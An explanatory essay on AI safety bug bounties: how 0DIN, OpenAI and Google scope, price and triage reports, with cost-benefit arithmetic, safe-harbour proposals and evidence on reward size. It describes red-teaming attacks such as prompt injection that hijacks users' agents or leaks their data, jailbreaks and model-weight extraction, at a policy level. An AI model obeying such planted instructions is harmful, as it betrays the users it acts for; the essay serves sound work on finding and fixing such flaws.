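# Paying outside testers and employees to report AI safety problems: when rewards are justified and what broad schemes cost

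## Who is paid for AI safety findings, and for what?

AI companies, governments and charities pay people to find and report ways in which AI systems could harm their users or the public. For example, a chatbot might give real help to someone building a biological weapon, or an AI agent (a model that can act by itself in a browser, an inbox or a codebase) might follow instructions that a stranger has planted in material it reads. Developers look for such behaviour before they release a model but do not find all of it, and payment is one way to get other people to look.

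Three groups are paid for AI safety findings. The first is outside testers, who are individuals with no tie to the developer, such as security researchers, academics and hobbyists. The second is evaluation organisations, which test models as their regular business. They include METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how much AI models can do unaided, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The third is the developers' own employees, who sometimes know of problems that nobody outside could see. Much of the work in all three groups is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses.

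Outside testers are mostly paid per finding, usually through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report flaws under published rules. Sponsors can also offer prizes for the best entries in a competition. Evaluation organisations are funded by fees, grants or public budgets, and developers sometimes give them free access to models or computing credits. Employees earn a salary, and in some fields governments pay whistleblower awards to insiders whose information leads to enforcement. Salaried evaluators are paid even when they find no flaw. A bounty hunter who spends a month failing to break a model earns nothing and has no financial reason to write up the attempt, although the developer would want to know the result.

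A broad scheme pays anyone for a wide range of findings, while a targeted scheme limits payment to certain people, certain findings or both. The value of either scheme depends on how many additional reports it brings in, meaning valid reports that nobody would have made without the payment. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post of June 2026, notes that many people already look for ways around a model's safeguards and post them online for their own entertainment. Paying for these findings may persuade some people to report them privately, but it produces little new knowledge.

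### From software bounties to safety bounties

The practice of paying outsiders to report flaws comes from software. Google has done so continuously for its web services since November 2010, and many other companies now do the same. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposed that AI developers try the method on bias and safety problems. It left open questions including how much to pay, how to judge submissions and when to publish the results, and it cautioned that bounties could not by themselves make a system safe. Such a scheme is now usually called a safety bug bounty. It pays for reports of harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system, which need not involve a conventional security flaw.

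Developers were slow to pay for reports of AI safety problems. OpenAI opened a bounty in April 2023 that covered only security flaws. In an early version of its rules, OpenAI excluded reports about what its models could be made to say because, it said, such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed people who found them to a web form and paid them nothing. Later that year Google (2023) extended its own rewards to AI products, but it would not pay for problems it already knew about, or for harm that someone could already do with other tools, such as getting an AI product to answer a dangerous question when the answer was already online. OpenAI did not open its public Safety Bug Bounty until 25 March 2026.

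### The path of a report

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla (the organisation behind the Firefox browser), pays for flaws in generative AI made by other companies. Suppose a tester has found a way to make a company's AI assistant change a user's files without permission. Under 0DIN's terms, she can first send a short summary that names the product. Within three business days, 0DIN tells her whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay, and she then decides whether to hand over the details.

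Once a tester submits a report, 0DIN triages it, which means reading, reproducing, grading and answering it. 0DIN aims to finish within two weeks, and the tester must keep the flaw secret in the meantime. The flaw must be unpublished and affect the latest generation of the model. The tester must not work for, or do business with, the company that makes the product, so a developer's own employees cannot receive this kind of payment. The report is valid if 0DIN confirms that the problem is real and within scope.

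A duplicate is a correct report of a problem that someone else has already reported, and it usually earns nothing. 0DIN pays for some duplicates. For a flaw of medium severity or above, testers who report it within seven days of the first submission share the bounty. If one report is better, they split what the weaker one would have earned, and the better one gets a top-up. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full bounty, the second gets half, the third gets a fifth, and anyone later gets only a credit. A low-severity flaw with a $500 bounty can therefore cost 0DIN $850 if three people report it. These rules make payment depend less on luck, since testers cannot see what others have already submitted.

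OpenAI's early security rules were stricter, promising credit only to the first person to report a unique flaw, and only if the report led to a change in code or configuration. Limiting credit to the first reporter matters more when testers often report the same flaw, as they now do. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a November 2026 post on its main bounty, puts duplicates at 15 times the 2023 figure and attributes the increase to testers' use of AI.

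0DIN pays up to $500 for low-severity findings, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe, and sets the exact amount at its own discretion. Such discretion is normal. For its security bounty, OpenAI started from the public severity scale of Bugcrowd, the company that hosts the programme, but reserved the right to change any grade and promised testers a detailed explanation if it lowered one. At 0DIN, the tester and the programme then make a contract, and 0DIN promises to pay within 30 days. Testers must supply a passport or other photo identification and a tax form, and those on a US sanctions list are not paid.

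0DIN cannot repair the flaws reported to it, because the products belong to someone else. It notifies the maker, who can ask for the full report and then has up to 120 days to fix the flaw before 0DIN publishes it. If three attempts to contact the maker over two weeks fail, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. These deadlines apply only to flaws in applications. For a flaw in a model itself, 0DIN sets no deadline and waits to publish until it judges that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. Under its main bounty, Google will automatically publish any report that is submitted from 1 December 2026 and earns $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is repaired.

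Testing someone else's system can look like attacking it, so many programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, though it refused to pay for the results.

### What the open programmes reward

OpenAI (2026) built its safety bounty mainly around agents. It pays testers who show that an attacker's text can take over another person's agent and make it do something harmful or leak that person's data, an attack known as prompt injection. The takeover must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also pays for reports that one of its agents does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, that a model reveals proprietary information related to its reasoning, or that someone can get around account bans or controls against automated use. Some of these rewards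 protect OpenAI more than they protect the public. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to harming users and a definite step would fix them.

The maximum reward for a safety finding is $7,500, which SecurityWeek says is for a consistently reproducible, high-severity problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it. At the time, OpenAI offered up to $100,000 for conventional security flaws, and it raised that maximum to $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

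OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards so that it produces what it was trained to refuse. It pays nothing for getting a model to swear or to give information that any search engine would find. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across many harmful questions, and pay far more for them, but in programmes that admit testers by invitation or application. Anyone may take part in the public programme, but it is a targeted scheme in the sense used above, since it rewards only a short list of findings.

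Google's dedicated AI programme, which opened in October 2025, has the same gap. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues" as out of scope. Google defines the scope by outcome, so hidden instructions that only make a model say something odd earn nothing, but the same instructions can earn a reward if they change a victim's account or leak private data. The base reward for altering a victim's account or data is $20,000 in flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps, and $15,000 in a second tier. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, probably because it includes bonuses. Before the new programme opened, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. Help Net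 Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reported that Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software on 1 October 2026, because of a surge of invalid automated submissions, and pointed testers to its other programmes.

0DIN does pay for jailbreaks, at $500 to $1,000 each according to its *Program Scope*, which covers about forty named models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It pays $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. For Anthropic's models, 0DIN doesn't accept jailbreaks about illicit drugs, and for several others it also rejects copyright violations. Whether $1,000 brings in more jailbreaks than $500 depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in reports received divided by the percentage change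 in reward. If doubling the reward brought 20% more reports, the elasticity would be 0.2.

### Why most vendors refuse

These three are among the more forthcoming. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build substantial AI products, sampled from the research firm Gartner's market lists. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the companies. Another 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 40% ran a bounty. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often vendors placed some of the more common kinds of problem in or out of scope.

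| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident falsehood) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small and cover vendors' written policies, which can differ from what vendors do. The code editor Cursor had no AI clause in its policy but still fixed flaws that began with prompt injection. The data also end in August 2025, when OpenAI was still sending safety reports to an unpaid form. Even so, it is fairly clear that vendors pay for AI flaws that break something a security team already protects, but mostly not for complaints about what the model says.

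Eight vendors gave insufficient demonstrable impact as a reason for exclusion, seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and five cited problems that nobody could reproduce reliably. Two said there was no direct repair to make, which is a reason for exclusion if bounties are meant to pay for repairs. OpenAI and Google have developed this reason furthest. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security hole, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in the feature and calls for protection against exploitation at scale.

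That argument still has some force, but less than it did. A developer can train a model on a reported jailbreak or add a filter that catches it, and developers run invitation-only programmes because they think universal jailbreaks are worth fixing one at a time. Google's other argument, which Piao and colleagues quote, is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This fails for the cases that safety researchers worry about most, because someone who gets weapons advice from a chatbot can endanger people outside the session. It would be decisive in ordinary security, where the attacker and the victim have to be different people.

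Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, and 5% of vendors treated such problems as reportable. The incident database relies on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least keep track of such reports, but do not conclude that vendors should pay for them.

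Vendors that pay for AI flaws generally price them much like other flaws. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top price for a conventional one.

### Six rewards

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had rewarded six reports under its public safety bounty, and that the average reward over the preceding three months was $250, the lowest sum it pays. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026. A few days after the announcement, Quinn counted two rewards on the programme's page, averaging $500 (*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). A private trial before the launch would explain both the earlier date and the two rewards so soon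 after the announcement, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one.

If the other four reports each earned the minimum, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total. For comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty, which is nearly twelve a month.

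The post's author thinks the likeliest explanation for the small number of rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Two other possible explanations are that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. A fourth is that the programme excludes jailbreaks, the kind of flaw amateurs most often find. It is hard for an outsider to defend any of these from the number of rewards alone, and OpenAI does not publish what it has accepted or rejected, or why. Few submissions would suggest that the programme is little known or its rewards are too small, while many submissions rejected as out of scope would suggest that the rules are the cause. If the systems were robust, many competent attempts would fail, but a bounty leaves no record of those.

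The post's sharpest objection is to the 50% threshold, because a rare success can still do great damage. The arithmetic supports this. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 5% of the time is far below OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker who tries it on fifty people's agents has a 92% chance of taking over at least one. The same formula gives the number of tries needed to reproduce an attack during triage. Five tries give a 97% chance of seeing a 50% attack work at least once, but a 5% attack needs 59 tries for a 95% chance. For most of those tries, it can look the same as an attack that never works.

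The threshold is an entry rule, a condition that makes submitting harder. Other examples are a deposit, a cap on submissions or a proven track record. The threshold saves OpenAI labour but misses some real flaws. It is somewhat less strict than the post's complaint suggests. In the announcement, it applies to hijacked agents, not to every category. The detailed rules, which the post quotes, also allow high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the tester can show that the result was not a fluke.

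The author proposes lowering the threshold, paying for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information, and having developers publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons. The author also wants the companies to study whether their safety bounties help, since they may make a negligible difference. Publishing examples would be the cheapest of these to start with. Google's new rule is a limited step toward this because it covers only reports that earned $10,000 or more, and OpenAI offers at most $7,500 for a safety report.

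## When is paying for a safety report worth the money?

Whether OpenAI spent its money well on those six rewards depends on how many of the reports would have arrived without payment and on what the programme cost to run. A payer who knew both could work out the net gain from a year of any such scheme:

net gain = *v* × (additional reports) − *r* × (reports paid) − *c* × (extra submissions) − *F*

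Here *v* is the value of one valid report to the payer, *r* is the average reward and *c* is the cost of triaging one submission. *F* is the programme's fixed cost, such as writing the rules and hiring a platform to host it. Extra submissions are those that arrive because the programme exists, including duplicates and worthless reports.

A reward scheme is valuable only for the additional reports it brings in, but the payer owes a reward for every eligible report, including those testers would have sent for free. Anyone willing to use OpenAI's unpaid web form in 2023 would also have accepted payment for the same report, and OpenAI would have gained nothing by paying them.

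The value of a report is the harm it prevents, which depends on how likely someone was to exploit the flaw and how much of the damage the developer can now stop. If the developer's own staff would have found the flaw two months later, the report is worth two months of protection. If the developer cannot or will not fix the flaw, the report is worth little, even if the work behind it was good.

Nobody can directly observe which reports exist only because of a reward, because that requires knowing what testers would have done without the money. The best a payer can do is compare reports before and after a change in rewards. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* for Google's main bounty, which raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024. They found that the number of high-value reports rose after the change.

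### A broad and a targeted scheme compared

The figures in this table are invented. Both schemes run for a year, and *v* is $20,000.

| | Broad scheme | Targeted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Additional reports | 6 | 4 |
| Rewards | 16 × $2,000 = $32,000 | 6 × $5,000 = $30,000 |
| Triage of extra submissions | 360 × $300 = $108,000 | 40 × $300 = $12,000 |
| Fixed cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $160,000 | $62,000 |
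| Value of additional reports | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Net gain | −$40,000 | $18,000 |

The broad scheme brings in more additional reports but still loses money. Ten of the sixteen reports it pays for would have come anyway, but triage costs far more than the rewards for those ten, taking about two-thirds of total spending. The quality of submissions therefore matters a lot to a broad scheme. At Google, according to Wang and colleagues, most reports do not lead to a bug in any product.

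The broad scheme produces two more additional reports than the targeted scheme and costs $98,000 more, or $49,000 for each of those reports. Both schemes therefore gain $134,000 at *v* = $49,000, and the broad scheme gains more at higher values. A developer that fears its model could help someone cause mass casualties may well value a report at more than $49,000, but one mainly worried about embarrassing output probably does not.

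With *v* still at $20,000, the broad scheme also overtakes the targeted one if triage costs less than about $119 per submission. Automating triage might bring the cost that low, but automation also makes submissions easier to write, which increases their number.

The example assumes that an additional report is worth the same in both schemes, but it could be worth more in either one. A targeted scheme can reserve its money for the most dangerous findings, while a broad one can bring in kinds of problems that nobody thought to list. For a new technology, that may be the best argument for a broad scheme.

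The same account gives a rule for raising a reward. Suppose the targeted scheme raises its reward by 10%, to $5,500. If the elasticity of supply is 0.2, it receives 2% more reports. It pays an extra $500 for each of the six reports it would have received anyway, or $3,000 in total, and gains 0.12 of a report. Each additional report therefore costs about $30,500, including its own reward. Leaving triage aside, a small increase pays for itself only if *v* is greater than *r* × (1 + 1/elasticity). A report must therefore be worth more than six times the reward at an elasticity of 0.2, but only more than one and a half times the reward at an elasticity of 2.

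### Transfers and real waste

The broad scheme pays $20,000 for reports that would have come anyway. This payment is a transfer from the payer to the testers, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. Triage is a real loss because engineers who review worthless reports could have spent that time on other work. Testers also lose time when they search and find nothing, or write up a flaw that someone else has already reported.

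A calculation of the net benefit to society therefore leaves out the rewards and subtracts the testers' time instead. Without the rewards, the broad scheme's loss shrinks from $40,000 to $8,000, and the targeted scheme's gain grows from $18,000 to $48,000. If each extra submission took $100 of a tester's time, the broad scheme would lose $44,000 and the targeted one would gain $44,000. Reports to a targeted scheme probably take longer to produce, but even if each took $1,000 of a tester's time, the scheme would still gain $8,000. These figures omit the time of people who search for weeks and submit nothing, because those people leave no record and can't be counted.

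A report's value to society can also differ from its value to the payer. When a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims are not the developer's customers, so a scheme that loses money for the developer may still be worth running for the public. That is a reason for governments and charities to pay part of the cost. But a charity with a fixed budget has to consider how much it pays for reports that testers would have sent anyway, because that money cannot fund other safety work.

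A report that a company would not have received without offering a reward may still not add to the number of flaws found overall. Google's higher rewards attracted a small number of highly productive researchers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that programmes compete for the same people. If those researchers would otherwise have found equally serious flaws elsewhere, Google gained reports that another company lost.

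### When a reward changes what testers do

A payment produces an additional report only if it changes a tester's decision. She will look for a flaw if

*s* × *r* + *b* > *e* + *d*

where *s* is the chance that her search ends in a paid report, *b* is the value to her of everything else she gets from it (learning, enjoyment, a publication), *e* is the cost of her time and equipment, and *d* is the loss she expects from a possible ban or lawsuit. Money helps when the inequality fails without the reward and holds with it.

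Paying for a safety report is most likely to be worth the money when finding the problem takes a lot of time and skill. A hobbyist can try a jailbreak in an evening for fun, but a universal jailbreak may take an expert weeks. If a search costs her $3,000 of time and succeeds one time in five, a reward under $15,000 does not cover her costs on average unless she benefits in another way. Her effort must also improve her chances of success. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which higher pay improved results if workers believed that trying harder would make a difference.

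The case for payment is weaker when people already have a reason to look. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, interviewed 24 people who hunt for software flaws, and eight said something other than money mattered more to them. One sought out unpaid programmes because flaws were easier to find there, and another reported flaws whether or not anyone paid. Novel attacks on AI models attract academics, who can publish them, but few people will repeat a known attack against forty products for its own sake, so rewards are better spent on dull work of this kind.

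A tester who has found a flaw can choose where to take it. For a jailbreak, a rival buyer such as 0DIN might offer her $500 to $1,000, and posting it online could bring her attention. The developer then has to match her best alternative, even though the flaw would have been found anyway. The payment gets the developer a private report instead of a public post or a sale, which is worth a lot if the buyer would use the flaw but little if the buyer would pass it on to the developer, as 0DIN does.

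Finally, the payer must be able to tell a real finding from a false one at a reasonable cost. A tester who hijacks an agent can show that a file left the victim's account. A claim that a model tends to deceive its users may be much more important, but checking it takes many trials and some agreement about what counts as deception, so the cost of triage, *c*, is higher. A programme that cannot check its findings will end up paying for persuasive reports, whether or not they are true.

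### When the obstacle is not money

A reward is a poor remedy when testers stay away because they fear being banned or sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the main AI developers' terms of service prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as attempting jailbreaks, and let developers close a tester's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The researchers knew of suspensions for public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended the most accounts, including those of an artist who was investigating whether its AI-generated images plagiarised existing work.

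Researchers also described subtler effects. Some might choose a milder attack than the one that worried them most, or test text when images were the greater danger. Others showed their results only to close contacts because they did not know what they were allowed to publish. If this is common, the missing reports are disproportionately the valuable ones. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who would benefit from the protection they were proposing, but it also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, which would make the problem look smaller than it is.

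Covering this risk with cash is expensive because a tester takes it on every search but earns a reward only when she succeeds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each search carries a 5% chance of losing an account she needs for other research, and that losing it would cost her $20,000. Her expected loss is $1,000 per search. If one search in ten earns a reward, the reward has to be $10,000 higher to make up for the risk. That increase alone is more than the $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's safety bounty. A credible promise not to ban her would cover the same risk for much less money.

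Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. Under the legal part, the developer promises not to sue, treats good-faith research within its disclosure rules as authorised under American anti-hacking law, and waives any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues the tester, the developer says publicly that the research was in good faith. In return, the tester agrees to stay within scope, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the developer not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. OpenAI voluntarily widened its own safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal.

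A developer's promise not to sue covers only civil claims. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, and only governments can change that. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this is a policy, not a law.

The technical promise, not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, is harder to keep, because a tester's messages look much like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, developers could run an open appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they had actually done, judged afterwards.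 This works well for lawsuits, but less well for an automatic filter, which has to decide whether to block someone before anyone knows who they are. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, vetting in advance is probably the only version a developer could responsibly accept.

Other testers lack the access that rigorous work often requires. For the leading commercial systems, outsiders can rarely get a version of the model that does not change, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the model as it was before safety training. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, observed that much of what was known about harm from AI came from academics and journalists who had limited access and often hostile relations with developers. They recommended bounties partly because bounties had helped end similar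 hostility in software security, but warned that developers would still have to look for flaws themselves before release.

Developers run access programmes for researchers, but according to Longpre and colleagues, applicants often heard nothing back, and many believed it helped to know someone at the company. Giving a researcher computing credits or deeper access also costs money, but unlike a bounty, it supports her work whether or not she finds anything.

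For academics, permission to publish may be the most valuable reward. 0DIN's rules set no date for publishing a flaw in a model, which could deter a doctoral student who values a paper more than $1,000. Professional bug hunters care less about credit, and Akgul and colleagues found that reputation was among their weakest motives. However, 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from published reports, so publication makes later searches easier as well as rewarding the author.

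Some reports never reach the developer because sending them is too much trouble. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company separately, since there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors.

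FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that extends a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, lets a tester fill in one form and send it to any developers, security agencies and incident databases she chooses. The form has six required fields and accepts every kind of flaw, and the tool stores nothing centrally. For reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, it directs people to the proper authorities instead. Its designers tested it with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or saves triage time.

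A shared form lowers *e*, and its standard format may also lower *c*. It could also raise the number of submissions, since people can send a worthless report to a dozen companies as easily as to one. Still, a report of a flaw that affects several developers' models is worth more than any one of them would pay for it, and sharing reports is an inexpensive way to capture that value.

### When small payments drive out other motives

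Psychologists have long argued that offering money can shrink a tester's other reasons for looking, *b*, which have so far been held constant. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci paid some students to solve puzzles. Once the payment stopped, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. If *b* falls by more than *s* × *r*, offering a reward reduces the number of people who look, an effect known as crowding out.

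The best-known evidence on small payments comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions like those in an IQ test. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three groups got 0.1 shekels (then worth about three US cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

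In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity from door to door. All ninety pairs were told that the cause was important and that their results would be published. Thirty pairs were offered no pay, thirty were promised 1% of what they collected, and thirty were promised 10%. The table shows the average result for each group.

| Payment | IQ test: correct answers out of 50 | Payment | Charity: shekels collected per pair |
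|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | None | 238.67 |
| 0.1 shekels per answer | 23.1 | 1% | 153.67 |
| 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 | 10% | 219.33 |
| 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 | | |

In both experiments the smallest payment produced the worst result. Larger payments raised test scores above the unpaid level, but in the charity experiment even a 10% commission only brought collections back to about the unpaid level. A charity that paid the 10% out of the donations would have kept about 197 shekels per pair, compared with 239 from unpaid volunteers.

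People who pay others do not seem to expect that a small payment can lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini offered another 53 students a shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay. Judging by the group averages, those who paid could expect to keep about 21 shekels, compared with 28 if they had offered nothing.

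The harm from small payments is less certain than the averages suggest. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), the working paper behind the article, lists every participant's result. If small payments had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the unpaid and 0.1-shekel groups would still appear by chance about 9% of the time, and the probability is similar for the charity result. Much of the gap comes from students who barely tried. Eleven in the 0.1-shekel group and six in the unpaid group scored below 16, and without them the averages are 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the ten best charity pairs still collected less with the 1% payment (316 shekels) than without it (439).

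Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the test scores in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings* and concluded that ability mattered more than pay. The middle student gave 24 correct answers in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group, the widest such gap between any two groups. Within the 1-shekel group, a fairly weak student and a fairly strong one were just as far apart, at 28 and 41. Rydval and Ortmann had to assume that students on the same pay tried about equally hard. If their conclusion is right, a reward may achieve more by attracting better testers than by making the same testers work harder.

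Professional testers differ from these students in their motives and their freedom to choose work. When Akgul and colleagues asked 159 bug hunters to rate the benefits of their work, money came first. The researchers estimated from the ratings that a hunter would rank money above learning 53% of the time and above altruism 75% of the time. People who already think of the activity as paid work have less unpaid motivation to lose when someone offers them money. Hunters also choose their own targets, so one who finds a reward insulting can go elsewhere, whereas the students had to sit through the test to collect their 60 shekels.

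Dessi and Rustichini give another reason the fixed fee matters. A student who gets a fee and no piece rate may conclude that the fee already covers the work, and feel obliged to do it properly. A small piece rate suggests that the fee alone does not cover it. Bug hunters get no fixed fee, so this explanation does not apply to them, though it might apply to a contracted evaluator or a salaried employee.

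Paying for reports can crowd out people's own motivation, and this risk is more serious for academics and volunteers, who are common in AI safety and do much of their work unpaid. OpenAI's minimum reward of $250 is generous for an hour's work but close to insulting for a month's. Gneezy, in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, also warns that a payment can work at first and still weaken people's own motivation. A developer that pays for reports for two years and then stops could end up with fewer than it used to get for free, which is a reason to try bounties first on findings that nobody was already reporting.

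## Do higher rewards bring better reports?

A programme that gets too few good reports can try paying more for them. Google did this on 11 July 2024 with its main bounty, whose rewards had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed about the same. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, a report of exceptional quality could earn 50% more, up to $151,515. Google's engineers said the rewards went up because its systems had become more secure and bugs therefore took much longer to find.

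Wang and colleagues studied what happened next, using 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted only security vulnerabilities, merged duplicates, and dated each bug by the day its report arrived. They left out bugs found through special grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its best researchers. For comparison, they used Google's programmes for abuse and for open-source software. Those programmes had kept their rewards about the same since 2022 and received 367 bugs from 199 researchers over the same two years.

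All the authors have Google affiliations, and one, Krzysztof Kotowicz, was among the engineers who announced the increase. They therefore had data no outsider has, but also some interest in showing that the increase worked. They still report several results that weaken the case that it did.

### The total number of bugs

The simplest test compares the average number of bugs Google received each month in the 18 months before the reward increase with the average for the six months from July 2024. Google received about 13 more bugs a month after the increase, a rise of more than a third. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 22, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But this comparison can't separate the effect of higher rewards from the effects of anything else that changed in the second half of 2024, including any growth already under way.

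A regression discontinuity design tries to remove that growth. It fits one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measures the gap between the lines at July. If the number of bugs had only been rising steadily, the lines would roughly meet. Wang and colleagues estimated a jump of 13 bugs, but with an interval from −2.5 to 28.6, which includes zero.

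A hard bug can take months to find, so a higher reward might lead to faster growth instead of a sudden jump. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the second line was steeper than the first. They estimated that monthly growth rose by 3.7 bugs, with an interval from −0.6 to 8.0, which again includes zero. Six months of data after the change is very little for either test. A separate test found that two lines fit the whole period better than one, which is evidence that something changed around July 2024 but not that the reward caused it.

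The comparison programmes offer some support. Their average rose from 14.9 bugs a month to 16.5, which could easily be chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed each of these programmes as if it had raised its rewards in July, they found no gap like the one for the main bounty. With three programmes in all, they treat this as a visual check and not a formal test. The comparison group also saw some change, since Google (2025) reported in its review of the year that payouts in the abuse programme grew by 40%.

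Google Cloud is a bigger complication. In October 2024 Google launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products, with similar rewards, and the announcement itself may have attracted people. Cloud products had accounted for roughly 40% of the main programme's bugs. When Wang and colleagues removed them from the whole period, leaving 500 bugs, the overall increase disappeared. But this result may understate the effect of higher rewards, because in December a large grant drew some of the best researchers away from ordinary work on the main programme, and the cloud programme had no such grant. The study therefore gives no firm estimate of how much the higher rewards raised the total.

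### Top-tier and high-merit bugs

The evidence is much stronger for the bugs Google most wanted. Wang and colleagues measured value by tier, severity and merit. A bug's tier describes the target, and the top tier covers domains where a flaw could have global impact. Severity describes the attack. The high-merit label is for reports of exceptional quality, which often contain something new.

Before the reward increase, Google received an average of one top-tier bug every three months, and afterwards it received more than three a month. These averages imply about six bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. The immediate jump and the faster growth that followed were both statistically significant. High-merit bugs rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7, with no clear jump in July but significantly faster growth from then on. Both increases remained without the cloud bugs.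 The number of high-severity bugs also rose, but their share of all bugs did not clearly change, and neither line-fitting test showed a significant effect.

The table shows the elasticity of supply for each group, based on the average reward Google paid. The groups overlap because one bug can be top-tier, severe and well reported.

| Kind of bug | Extra bugs a month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
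| All bugs | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier | 2.9 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The 7.24 estimate is imprecise because it rests on about six bugs before the increase. Its interval supports the claim that top-tier bugs grew at least twice as fast as the reward in percentage terms, but the factor could be as low as two or as high as thirty. For high-merit bugs, the interval extends below 1, so they may have grown more slowly than the reward. The interval for severe bugs lies entirely below 1, so their number grew more slowly than the reward. For all bugs together, the break-even rule above implies that a report would have to be worth between three and twelve times its reward to justify a small general increase.

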